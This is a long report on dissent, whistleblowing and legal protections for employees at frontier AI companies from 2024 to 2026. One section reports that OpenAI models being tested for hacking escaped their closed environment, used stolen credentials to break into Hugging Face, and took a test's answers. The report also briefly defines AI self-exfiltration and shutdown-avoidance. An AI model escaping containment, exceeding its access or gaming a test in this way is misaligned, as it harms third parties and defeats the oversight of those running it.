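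His comment spread quickly. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox, and according to AIWI, OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he "did not know this was happening", in a post reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

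Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity. His signature doesn't prove that he knew about the threat, since chief executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely. But other senior executives had signed the separation letter and the non-disparagement agreement, where the terms were hard to miss. The chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted that staff had noticed the problem about a month before the story appeared.

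On 23 May OpenAI told current and former employees that it would not cancel vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones, except where the commitment not to disparage was mutual. It did not release anyone from the confidentiality agreements they had signed on joining. Only five people have said publicly that OpenAI released them, and there is no public list of who was notified.

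There is strong evidence that Kokotajlo's disclosure caused this change. OpenAI had left the terms in place for weeks after noticing the problem, then withdrew them within a week of the Vox story. Anthropic had similar terms in its severance agreements. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce them in existing agreements.

Kokotajlo kept his equity. If Altman was right that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's, the threat had kept people quiet for years without ever being carried out.

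### Leike and Aschenbrenner

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the company's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Both resigned in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Salib (2024) writes that Leike resigned "explicitly in protest". On the day Vox described the exit agreements, Leike wrote on X that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had not given the team the computing power the company had promised.

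Leike spoke out before OpenAI withdrew its exit terms, but he had left only days earlier and may not yet have had to decide whether to sign them. Altman publicly agreed with him that the company had more to do. Within two weeks, Leike joined Anthropic to lead similar research.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a younger member of the same team, in April, reportedly for leaking. In a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had shared a brainstorming document on safety and security with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal practice. He also said he had earlier sent board members a memo calling the company's security inadequate against foreign spies, and that OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

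Both sides agree that he sent a document outside the company, but they disagree about whether it was confidential and how much the memo mattered. Nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to settle either point. He hadn't criticised the company publicly before it dismissed him, so if this was a sanction, it was for something he said internally. In June he published a 165-page essay on the path to superintelligence. He then started an investment fund based on the essay's ideas, and by 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion.

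### The letter of June 2024

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer, organised an open letter with free legal help from the Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig. The letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), argued that AI companies know a lot about their systems' dangers that they don't have to disclose. It argued that employees were among the few people who could hold them to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

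The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let current and former employees raise such concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
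4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

There were 13 signatories, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind:

| | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Former OpenAI | 5 | 2 |
| Current OpenAI | 0 | 4 |
| Former Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |
| Current Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |

Every current OpenAI employee who signed the right-to-warn letter did so anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The well-known researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

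The fourth principle drew the most serious objection. The signatories wanted employees to remain free to take their concerns to the public until their company had an adequate anonymous process, but the letter didn't say who would judge whether a process was adequate. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected on X that this would in effect let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that leaks from an AI company could be dangerous. He also predicted that product teams would stop including safety staff in sensitive discussions.

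The objection is reasonable, since details of how to build or misuse a powerful model could help a rival or a criminal. The letter said that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, but that still leaves employees to decide what is necessary. Achiam's prediction also describes an informal sanction. He presented being left out of meetings as a natural result of lost trust, but the person left out would find it hard to distinguish from punishment.

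Others thought the letter said too little. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in that day's New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied doing so. Platformer accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*.

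### Were the contracts keeping people quiet?

OpenAI's retreat offers a rare test of how much penalties deter people from speaking, because the penalty fell suddenly and publicly. Some people spoke soon afterwards, but only seven former OpenAI employees signed the right-to-warn letter, two of them anonymously, out of perhaps 500 who had been bound by the old terms. Twelve former employees later filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying to employees about the exit agreements.

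The small numbers suggest that most former employees had no strong wish to denounce OpenAI. Many had not worked on safety. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the great majority of staff threatened to leave unless he returned, and Platformer judged that most seemed content afterwards. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had worked with the company for two years, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he had never found people there privately laughing at those who took safety seriously, though he had mostly met people interested in safety.

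The test has limits, though. The confidentiality agreements remained, and some former employees may not have received or trusted the release. They also still held equity in OpenAI, so public criticism could make them poorer even if the company did not retaliate.

### What became of the signatories

Most of the people who signed by name have since done well. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Jacob Hilton heads the Alignment Research Center, and Saunders and Ziegler work at Anthropic. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and MIT Technology Review put him on its list of innovators under 35. Less is known about the other two, Carroll Wainwright and Ramana Kumar.

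Rival companies and well-funded charities were hiring safety researchers, so breaking with one employer did not mean leaving the field. The junior chemists who signed Leo Szilard's petition in 1945 had no such alternative, because the government ran all the weapons laboratories. But the people most likely to sign by name were those who already had other options. Nobody can check what happened to the six anonymous signatories, including the four who had the most to lose.

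### From the letter to the law

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that the company's agreements illegally discouraged people from reporting to regulators. The SEC bars companies from obstructing reports of possible securities violations, such as misleading investors. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements that month, and Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to him in August. The SEC has not announced any action.

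California passed the first American law written for AI whistleblowers, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection. The law protects any employee who reports a violation of it, including a company's false statements about its own safety measures. Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a danger that breaks no law.

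That danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack directed by a person would not count, whatever its size.

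Under California's SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and much of the burden of proof shifts to the employer. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, while other breaches of the law can cost a company up to $1 million. Lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower section late in the process, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), even though AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for dangers.

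The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would go further. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, without requiring a minimum number of deaths. It would also protect reports of security flaws that could let someone steal a model, and void any contract that waived these rights. PolicyRisk's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes the bill as covering former employees and contractors. But *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) presents contractor protection as an improvement in a later version, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

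A 2019 European Union directive protects workers, former workers and contractors who report breaches of EU law. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act. Unlike the American measures, the directive can protect people who go to the press, if official channels have failed or the public is in imminent danger.

| Measure | Who it protects | What they can report | Position in late 2026 |
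|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rules | People who report to the SEC | Possible securities violations | In force; no known result from the 2024 complaint |
| SB 53 and California labour law | Employees | Any violation of law; for covered employees, also catastrophic risks | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, and probably contractors | Violations, security flaws, and substantial and specific dangers | Before Congress |
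| EU directive and AI Act | Workers, former workers, contractors, and relatives at risk of retaliation | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | In force |

Congress could still weaken California's SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal that would override state AI laws. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI in September 2026 but thought they might take some time to do it.

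### How much the dissenters changed

The dissenters of 2024 had their clearest influence on the federal bill, which has not become law. Senator Chuck Grassley had written to Altman about the agreements, and his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. Bullock and Arnold also credit the controversy with convincing lawmakers that new legislation was necessary.

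Their link to SB 53 is weaker. AIWI says the case influenced the law, but AIWI helps whistleblowers and so has reason to think that whistleblowing works. The Assembly committee instead traced SB 53 to an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and to the expert group he then appointed. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 that February, before Kokotajlo resigned, and it included whistleblower protections by the time of the veto.

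The expert group endorsed whistleblower protections in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). But SB 53 already dealt with whistleblowers that February (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), so the group did not originate the idea. Lessig, the letter's lawyer, reviewed a draft of the group's report. The dissenters probably helped keep whistleblowing on the agenda, but California might well have passed something similar without them.

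The EU's whistleblower protections came about independently of the OpenAI employees who spoke out in 2024. The EU had adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and the European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, a month before Kokotajlo resigned.

### What the laws leave out

None of these laws would clearly have protected Kokotajlo. He had concluded that OpenAI would probably behave irresponsibly, but he didn't report a crime or a specific danger. Bullock and Arnold expect that even the federal bill would not cover fears of highly speculative harms. He also spoke to the public, and SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports to government or within the company but not statements to the media.

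SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities, according to the text published by CounselStack, but it does not stop a company from asking a departing researcher to promise never to criticise it in public. OpenAI gave up such promises voluntarily, and its decision did not bind Google DeepMind.

Current law also only partly protects employees who report conduct that is dangerous but lawful. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of the environment where the company was testing the model's hacking skills and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether any current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

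Informal sanctions are even harder to address by law because they leave so little evidence for a court. They can also hurt people other than the whistleblower. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53, unlike the EU directive, does not protect the whistleblower's family, although in the San Francisco Bay Area both members of a couple often work in AI.

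## Speaking while still employed at an AI company, 2025–2026

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign the 2024 right-to-warn letter by name. In September 2025 he turned down a stronger request, for safety researchers at AI companies to say publicly that they would rather everyone stopped. He did not expect the company to fire him for it, but he thought that speaking this way could reduce his influence over his employer, make senior managers warier of safety researchers in general, and end his permission to give interviews, all of which a court would struggle to recognise as punishment.

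### The request

In an essay on LessWrong, Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau addressed people who had joined AI companies to make the technology safer but privately thought the race to build it was unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or loss of control. They argued that these people could keep their jobs but should say openly that they would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and should press their employers to promise not to retaliate.

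Their argument relied on something close to pluralistic ignorance. Companies and governments are unlikely to agree to stop unless each knows that others want to, and employees who keep that wish private make it look rarer than it is.

The essay also asked other people worried about AI to praise employees who spoke out, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who joined a company and said nothing. One commenter called this an attempted threat. A defender of the essay replied that nobody is owed respect or friendship. That may be true, but withdrawing respect is still an informal sanction, and many safety researchers have friends in this community. They could lose standing at work if they speak out, and among their friends if they don't. Another commenter pointed out that such a norm could eventually push people to make statements more extreme than their real views, which would be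 preference falsification in the opposite direction from hiding their concerns.

Buteau included a conversation based on many he had with friends at AI companies. In it, a friend says that supporting an international agreement would mean losing face with colleagues, and later that it might mean losing the job. Buteau was arguing a case and had disguised the details, so the conversation is weak evidence of what any company would do, but better evidence that some employees are afraid.

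### Nanda's reply and Soares's objection

Nanda disagreed with the essay's premise. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic and that governments would probably carry it out badly. He also did not think the technical problem was so hard that every other plan was doomed. He asked readers to consider that people might stay silent because they disagreed, before concluding that the companies had corrupted them.

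He also argued that speaking out would do little good, even if the speaker wanted a ban. A statement would achieve nothing unless people noticed it, and then some colleagues would be annoyed at the trouble it might cause the company, and the speaker would find it harder to change things from inside. He believed his own work at DeepMind made the world safer, through his research and by persuading the company to take specific precautions.

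Nate Soares, who had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied that politicians did not know whether to believe the warnings. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. He said several elected officials had told him they noticed what people at the companies were not saying. Company leaders talked about risk but did not ask governments to shut down all the companies, including their own. He thought researchers who hid their support for a shutdown to protect their influence were contributing to the political inaction they gave as a reason for staying quiet.

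Nanda doubted that a few more people speaking out would matter when Geoffrey Hinton was already saying similar things. Nanda would have been shocked if more than 50 of the companies' thousands of employees had backed a call to shut everything down. Soares conceded that 50 might be hard to reach, but thought that a dozen respected people inside one company could make the opinion acceptable there, and that others would follow.

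This is partly a disagreement about thresholds. Soares was counting on a few senior people to make it easier for the rest to speak. But someone who thinks a ban is a mistake will not call for one, however many colleagues do. If Nanda was right that many safety researchers sincerely disagreed, fairly few would have called for a ban even with every penalty removed. Many more than 50 employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement the following July, but it asked for less than a ban, so it does not show how many would have publicly supported one.

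Nanda and Soares disagreed less about tactics. Nanda was more optimistic about researchers writing internal memos or sharing frightening examples of AI behaviour on the company's message channels. Soares agreed that for someone without a public profile, this might do even more good than speaking publicly. He was more concerned about researchers with a public profile, because when they talked cheerfully about technical progress, listeners concluded that the scientists had things under control.

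### Permission to speak to the press

Nanda then explained how he thought large companies handle interviews. He was describing companies in general, and his account was roughly as follows:

1. An employee needs permission to speak on the record to a journalist or appear on a podcast. The company gives it to people it trusts not to produce a damaging headline.
2. Communications staff often require the right to edit a podcast before it comes out. The podcast's makers want to interview other employees later, so they have a reason to agree.
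3. An employee who says something embarrassing may get a warning, and after that may stop getting permission.
4. Giving interviews after being told not to could be grounds for dismissal, especially if the employee did it repeatedly on prominent programmes.

Researchers learn to work within these limits. One method is jargon that is hard to turn into a headline, such as "self-exfiltration" for an AI system escaping from its data centre. Nanda said he tried to say only true things and avoided topics on which he could say nothing worthwhile. He thought an outspoken social media post was much less risky than an unauthorised interview.

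He had recently given a long interview to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, and admitted that viewers who assumed he was saying everything he thought might draw some wrong conclusions. He called this a real drawback but one worth accepting, and said audiences should expect anyone representing a large company to hold something back. That is sensible advice for people who know how companies work, but a legislator watching a safety researcher calmly explain an experiment may not think to apply it.

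Soares thought a company that withdrew permission over a passing remark would be using its safety researchers to make the race look respectable, and that those researchers should probably work somewhere else. He suggested that a researcher who received a warning first test the policy by explaining why this subject was different and seeing whether senior managers backed the communications staff. Nanda replied that the job of the staff who approve interviews is to protect the company's image, and that their decisions reveal little about how other managers would treat a safety problem.

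Nanda is probably right about how large companies work, but that doesn't reduce the effect on public knowledge. An employer can also withdraw this permission without giving a reason, and outsiders won't know that an interview was prevented. Careful people will be overrepresented among those who do appear.

### A penalty that falls on colleagues

Nanda thought companies would avoid firing someone for an opinion about AI risk because it would create a martyr. He worried more that senior managers would come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them. He said this had probably happened to some extent already, after several waves of safety staff left OpenAI and its board tried to remove Sam Altman. He was talking about managers who would prefer that staff kept quiet, and he did not expect serious retaliation.

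In the threshold model, each person considers only the consequences for themselves. But if one person's statement makes managers trust the whole team less, teammates who share the worry have a reason to discourage it, and a considerate researcher may keep quiet for their sake, even if managers threaten no one.

A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind had once agreed with Nanda but now sided with Soares. He remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly, stronger at OpenAI than at DeepMind, though in hindsight he often could not identify anything specific to be afraid of. Even when he hardly cared whether he stayed at OpenAI, he was scared of making people angry enough to fire him. He came to think that most people in an organisation watch one another's reactions instead of acting on what they believe, and that trying to influence a company quietly can strengthen the taboo on speaking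 publicly. If he is right, actual punishments are a poor measure of how afraid employees are.

### Employees who said it anyway

Some current employees responded to the essay immediately by stating their views. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it killing everyone "seems really bad and I wish we could coordinate to not do that" (quoted in Transformer's *The UN can take on AI without Trump*). He said he had been loud about this many times before. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic partly agreed, saying "I think it would be better if nobody was building AGI", but he did not expect that to happen.

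Another Anthropic employee, who works on making the company's models more capable, went further, calling the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and saying that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. He regularly said such things inside the company and had not found that it hurt him much socially, though he did not expect the same elsewhere. One participant who opposed any ban or pause still supported Gao speaking his mind, and thought OpenAI needed a culture where staff felt free to do so.

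Gao was still on OpenAI's technical staff in July 2026, when he compared the coming acceleration of AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

These examples show that an employee could criticise the race by name and remain employed, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. They are weaker evidence of the consequences a typical colleague would face, because the people most likely to speak are those who expect little penalty. Nanda also pointed out that Gao's statement was much milder than what the essay had asked for. Someone who opposed a ban, or who expected researchers to solve the safety problem in time, could agree with the statement. Companies may find it easier to tolerate a wish for coordination than a demand that the government close them down.

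### Achiam and the subpoenas

About two weeks after that debate, a senior OpenAI employee criticised the company's own conduct. OpenAI was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk, and in August 2025 it had subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode had supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, and filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments. Calvin waited until the governor had signed the law, then on 10 October publicly accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. He said the company had demanded all his private communications about the bill.

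Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded the same day in a personal capacity. He wrote that speaking up was "possibly a risk to my whole career" but that OpenAI's conduct "doesn't seem great" (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but said it must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied to Calvin that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with its competitors.

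Achiam was an unlikely critic of OpenAI. In 2024 he had opposed the right-to-warn letter because he thought it would let staff leak secrets on their own judgement. His own criticism disclosed nothing secret, and his team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting all of humanity. If even he thought a mild public criticism might endanger his career, more junior staff had reason to expect worse. However, he may have been exaggerating the risk a little for effect, and he was criticising legal tactics rather than claiming that the company's models are dangerous.

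OpenAI later disbanded the mission alignment team and moved its seven employees to other teams, while Achiam became the company's "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. There is no evidence that the remark led to these changes. Outsiders can't tell whether the new title was a promotion, a sideways move or a polite way of taking away a team, and Achiam might not be sure either.

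### Tracing leaks

Employees can talk to journalists anonymously, but OpenAI has reportedly made that harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes the company's method, citing a report in The Information that relied on one unnamed source. When an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, its security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The system looks for files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

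The company has legitimate reasons to look for leaks, since rivals and foreign governments would like its secrets. The method is also of little use against someone who expresses an opinion without revealing internal facts. But a warning without facts is easy to dismiss, as the right-to-warn signatories found when critics asked them for specifics. The details that would make a warning convincing also narrow the list of suspects. If someone reveals a safety concern raised in a meeting of six, for example, the company has only six people to suspect, rather than the thousands who could have read a widely shared document.

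If employees think the tool might work, even without knowing whether it does, anonymity no longer lowers their threshold for speaking out as much.

### What the companies promise

The companies' written promises mostly cover concerns raised inside the company. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who assess or manage catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers. The company must update the person who made the report monthly on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. But the company investigates itself, whereas the right-to-warn letter had called for a channel that also reached regulators and an independent organisation.

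OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024 and runs an anonymous hotline. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which set out its safety commitments, let staff anonymously report breaches to the official in charge of the policy. In the same document, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. That promise came closer to protecting public speech than a hotline does. Google DeepMind said in 2026 that it would not enforce its lifelong ban on criticism, but this assurance applied to people who had left.

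A ban on retaliation can protect someone who reports a danger through the hotline. Whether it helps a researcher whose employer stops approving their interview requests is much less clear, because the company can say that nobody is entitled to give interviews on its behalf. Anthropic's promise about contracts does not cover this either. A company could try to close this gap by stating which opinions about AI risk its staff may express in an interview without losing permission to give future ones.

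### Do the quiet employees agree with the warnings?

Many employees may not share their leaders' stated fears about extinction, and in a separate discussion Gao thought this was fairly normal. For most people a job is a job, he wrote, and they care more about their pay, their families and whether their colleagues are pleasant. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, and new groups brought the culture of Google or Amazon with them. He did not think a taboo was needed to explain why colleagues left such a deep disagreement unresolved.

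Other OpenAI staff have described enthusiasm for advanced AI rather than alarm they felt unable to voice. Jerry Tworek joked that everyone there believed AGI "should have been built yesterday", Transformer reported. In the September debate, an OpenAI employee wrote that dangerous superintelligence was a serious long-term threat, but that the chance of it killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny. He felt good about making the company's models more capable. He opposed a pause because it would deprive people of the benefits, but was willing to support a ban limited to dangerous kinds of superintelligence.

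Some researchers may also stay silent because they don't know the arguments for concern, rather than because they are hiding their agreement. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried. But the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The survey also covered AI experts generally, not just staff at frontier companies. Mild concern was common, with 78 percent agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though this falls well short of wanting a ban.

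Gao also said that many people worried about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who do join often become stressed and leave. He knew of only one person, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the company had arguably fired for acting on such beliefs, and he called even that case complicated. Most of the others, he said, left because they felt sidelined or unhappy. If managers sideline worried employees until they leave, the remaining staff will sincerely be less worried. An anonymous poll of current staff would then record their disagreement but not the earlier sanction, so a useful poll would have to include people who left.

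The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the support group that studied the Kokotajlo case, has surveyed employees at frontier companies about what stops them from speaking up, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Such a survey can show which channels employees know about and trust, but it is less useful for measuring how many are afraid, because worried employees are more likely to answer a whistleblower group.

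Better data could separate the two explanations, because they predict different things:

| Evidence | If fear explains most of the silence | If disagreement explains most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy anonymous poll | Much more worry than staff express by name | About as much worry as staff express by name |
| The same people before and after leaving | They become more critical soon after they leave | Their views change little |
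| Similar teams at different companies | Staff speak less where they expect harsher treatment, even if their private views match | Differences in speech follow differences in private views |
| Guesses about colleagues | Staff underestimate how many share their worry | Guesses are roughly accurate |

The last row tests for pluralistic ignorance rather than fear, so readers would need to consider it alongside the other rows. Leaving a company can change what someone believes as well as what they feel free to say.

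Employees might not trust their employer, or anyone else, to keep a poll anonymous. A list experiment avoids the need for that trust. Half the staff see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would support a global halt to frontier AI development". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 40 percent of staff support a halt, but no individual has revealed their view on it. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question. With 200 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 3,000 people in each half. The method could work across several companies, but not in a safety team of 30.

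The companies could also record how many interviews their safety researchers asked to give in a year, how many the communications staff refused, and what the staff cut from the rest.

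## The "Pacing the Frontier" statement, July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of competing AI companies published a statement asking the US government to help create ways to slow AI development if that became necessary. One signatory, Neel Nanda, had doubted ten months earlier that even 50 such employees would back a call to shut everything down. But the statement did not call for a shutdown or an immediate slowdown, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it the same day, so it is debatable whether most of the signatories were dissenting.

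### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Employees of rival companies had already acted together once that year. In February, Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was asking Google and OpenAI to allow those uses. Staff at those two companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to refuse as well. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes their explanation that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

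The organisers designed the letter to solve that problem. They verified signatures, so that people at each company could trust the count from the other, and they let signatories withhold their names. They said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. By the first evening, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed. Two days later the totals were 573 and 93, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. By 10 March, Fortune (2026) put the combined figure at nearly 900. This looks like a cascade, although many of the later signatories may not have heard of the letter on the first day.

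The companies gave way even though they knew one another's positions. Sam Altman said on 27 February that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), but OpenAI signed its own military deal the next day. Google later signed one too. Employees learned one another's views from the letter, but managers made the decisions and still had reason to fear losing the work to a competitor. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the dispute.

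### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the system was its own. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in a closed environment. The models found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and other flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems and take the answers to the test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Axios reported that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training.

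The statement came out a week after OpenAI's announcement. The break-in probably persuaded some people to sign, and Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it "a clear and undeniable warning sign" in a comment beside his signature. It is less likely to have inspired the statement, because the text doesn't mention it and a week is very little time to agree on wording and collect more than a thousand names at rival companies.

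Both companies had also raised the idea in June. Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global pause, and its co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, according to Philstar (2026). A few days later, OpenAI suggested an international body that could "slow frontier development if necessary", according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026).

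### What the statement asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It argues that society may therefore need to buy time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

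They did not say what those tools would be. Nolan reports that some experts have something like nuclear arms control in mind, with a way to verify that every company is slowing down at the same time. Anthropic had warned in June that this would be harder than arms control, because AI training is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

Some news reports made the request sound stronger than it was. A CNN story republished by ABC7 Los Angeles, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), said the employees had urged the government to slow AI development. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". People who sign a cautious statement may therefore still have to defend themselves to colleagues who read only the headline.

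### Who signed

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the statement, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode's general counsel a year earlier. Joshua Achiam, who had said that criticising OpenAI's subpoenas might endanger his career, signed the statement, as did Leo Gao and Evan Hubinger.

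The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch and 1,273 two days later, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives a count of 1,324 by 2 August. About 86 percent of those 1,324 names were therefore there on the first day, whereas most people who signed the February letter signed after it came out. The July organisers had evidently gathered most of their names in advance, much as in the confidential pledge in the threshold model.

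Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), quotes the results, shown here with each company's position:

| Employer | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Company endorsed it; chief executive signed |
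| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Company endorsed it; chief scientist signed |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | No reported endorsement; head of AI safety signed |

These shares are rough. Some employees have no LinkedIn profile, and some former employees never update theirs. Trask counted signatures by searching the page for each company's name, so his totals could also include mentions in the comments.

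The figure for Google is the least reliable. Alphabet, its parent company, employs nearly 200,000 people, so the LinkedIn number presumably covers mostly DeepMind. But the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer in its cloud business. 199 people would be about 0.1 percent of Alphabet's whole workforce. The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is more reliable, because their shares would match only if OpenAI had as few as about 3,600 employees.

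People who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid, or never heard of the statement. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff, so many junior employees may not have been asked.

### Was it dissent?

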